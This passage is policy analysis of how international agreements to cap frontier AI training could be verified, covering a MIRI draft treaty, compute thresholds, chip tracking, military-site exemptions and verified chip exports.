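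A country could also break the agreement openly, because the chips would still exist. The 10,000 chips in the example could pass the threshold of 10^24 operations in three days. That would not by itself produce superintelligence, but other countries might have little time to decide what to do. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries years of warning, at a huge economic cost. The draft would let countries keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on inspectors and the threat of force to prevent a breakout.

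Some critics would fear the power the agreement gives governments to track chips, approve training and monitor scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of fewer than ten people. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near. If it is far off or impossible, governments would gain these powers to prevent a danger that did not exist.

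India would object for a different reason. The ceiling would meet its usual demand for equal treatment, since it would be the same for everyone. But American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run above 10^22 operations, wherever it took place, so an Indian company that wanted to train a model for a few weeks on 16 chips would need permission from Washington and Beijing. India would be very unlikely to accept this without a seat on the Council.

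Yet the draft needs countries like India more than one might expect of a bilateral agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. An agreement between the two therefore could not last long without India and Europe.

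### Limits that inspectors cannot remove

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that needs the example's 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. A site that intelligence services could probably find would shrink to one they might easily miss. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

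Scher and colleagues want to slow this trend by restricting research. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently stop a capability from spreading, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time. Governments could watch the most advanced models, learn what they can do and prepare defences before others could build similar models. This much more modest aim would be worthwhile even if inspectors could monitor only the largest projects for a few years.

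Military secrecy limits verification in a way that better sensors will not fix. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have large data centres that they will not want foreigners to enter. The MIRI draft allows lighter and more automated checks at such places. Neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to sign without that exception, but it could lead each to suspect the other of hiding a forbidden project inside a military site.

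Another basic problem is that it is hard to check how people use software. The same model can help a company fix its security flaws or help an army find flaws to attack. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to read the users' requests and the model's answers, which are among the secrets a government most wants to protect. Rules on military use are therefore poor candidates for an early agreement with strict verification.

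### Commitments that need little checking

A country that receives a warning about an incident can check parts of the warning without inspectors, as the imagined attack on a hospital showed. It is harder to tell when a partner has failed to report an incident, though a country that discovers such a failure will trust its partner less.

*The Closing Window* recommends an exchange of data-centre locations, which would also need little checking. The United States and China probably know where most of each other's largest sites are, so the exchange would reveal fairly little, and satellites could confirm much of it. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases, which were surely more sensitive.

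A promise to test public models before release needs somewhat more checking. Governments could agree on the tests and let each other try the released products. This would cover the products that criminals and terrorists can most easily reach, but not secret models. A developer could use a sealed computing room to prove that a particular model had passed, without anyone searching the country for hidden chips.

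Research on verification is a good subject for cooperation. Both sides have to trust the sensors and sealed rooms, so they have a reason to design them together, publish the plans and pay experts to attack them. Chinese and American engineers could do this without showing each other a frontier model. They would have to be careful with the finer details of chip security, because a published weakness could help cheats as well as inspectors.

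Such equipment could have its first real use in chip exports. Baker and colleagues suggest that verified limits on how buyers use American chips could replace some bans on selling them. China could receive a few thousand chips for a civilian data centre that accepted monitoring, and lose further deliveries if it interfered with the equipment. Both governments would learn whether the equipment worked while few chips were at stake.
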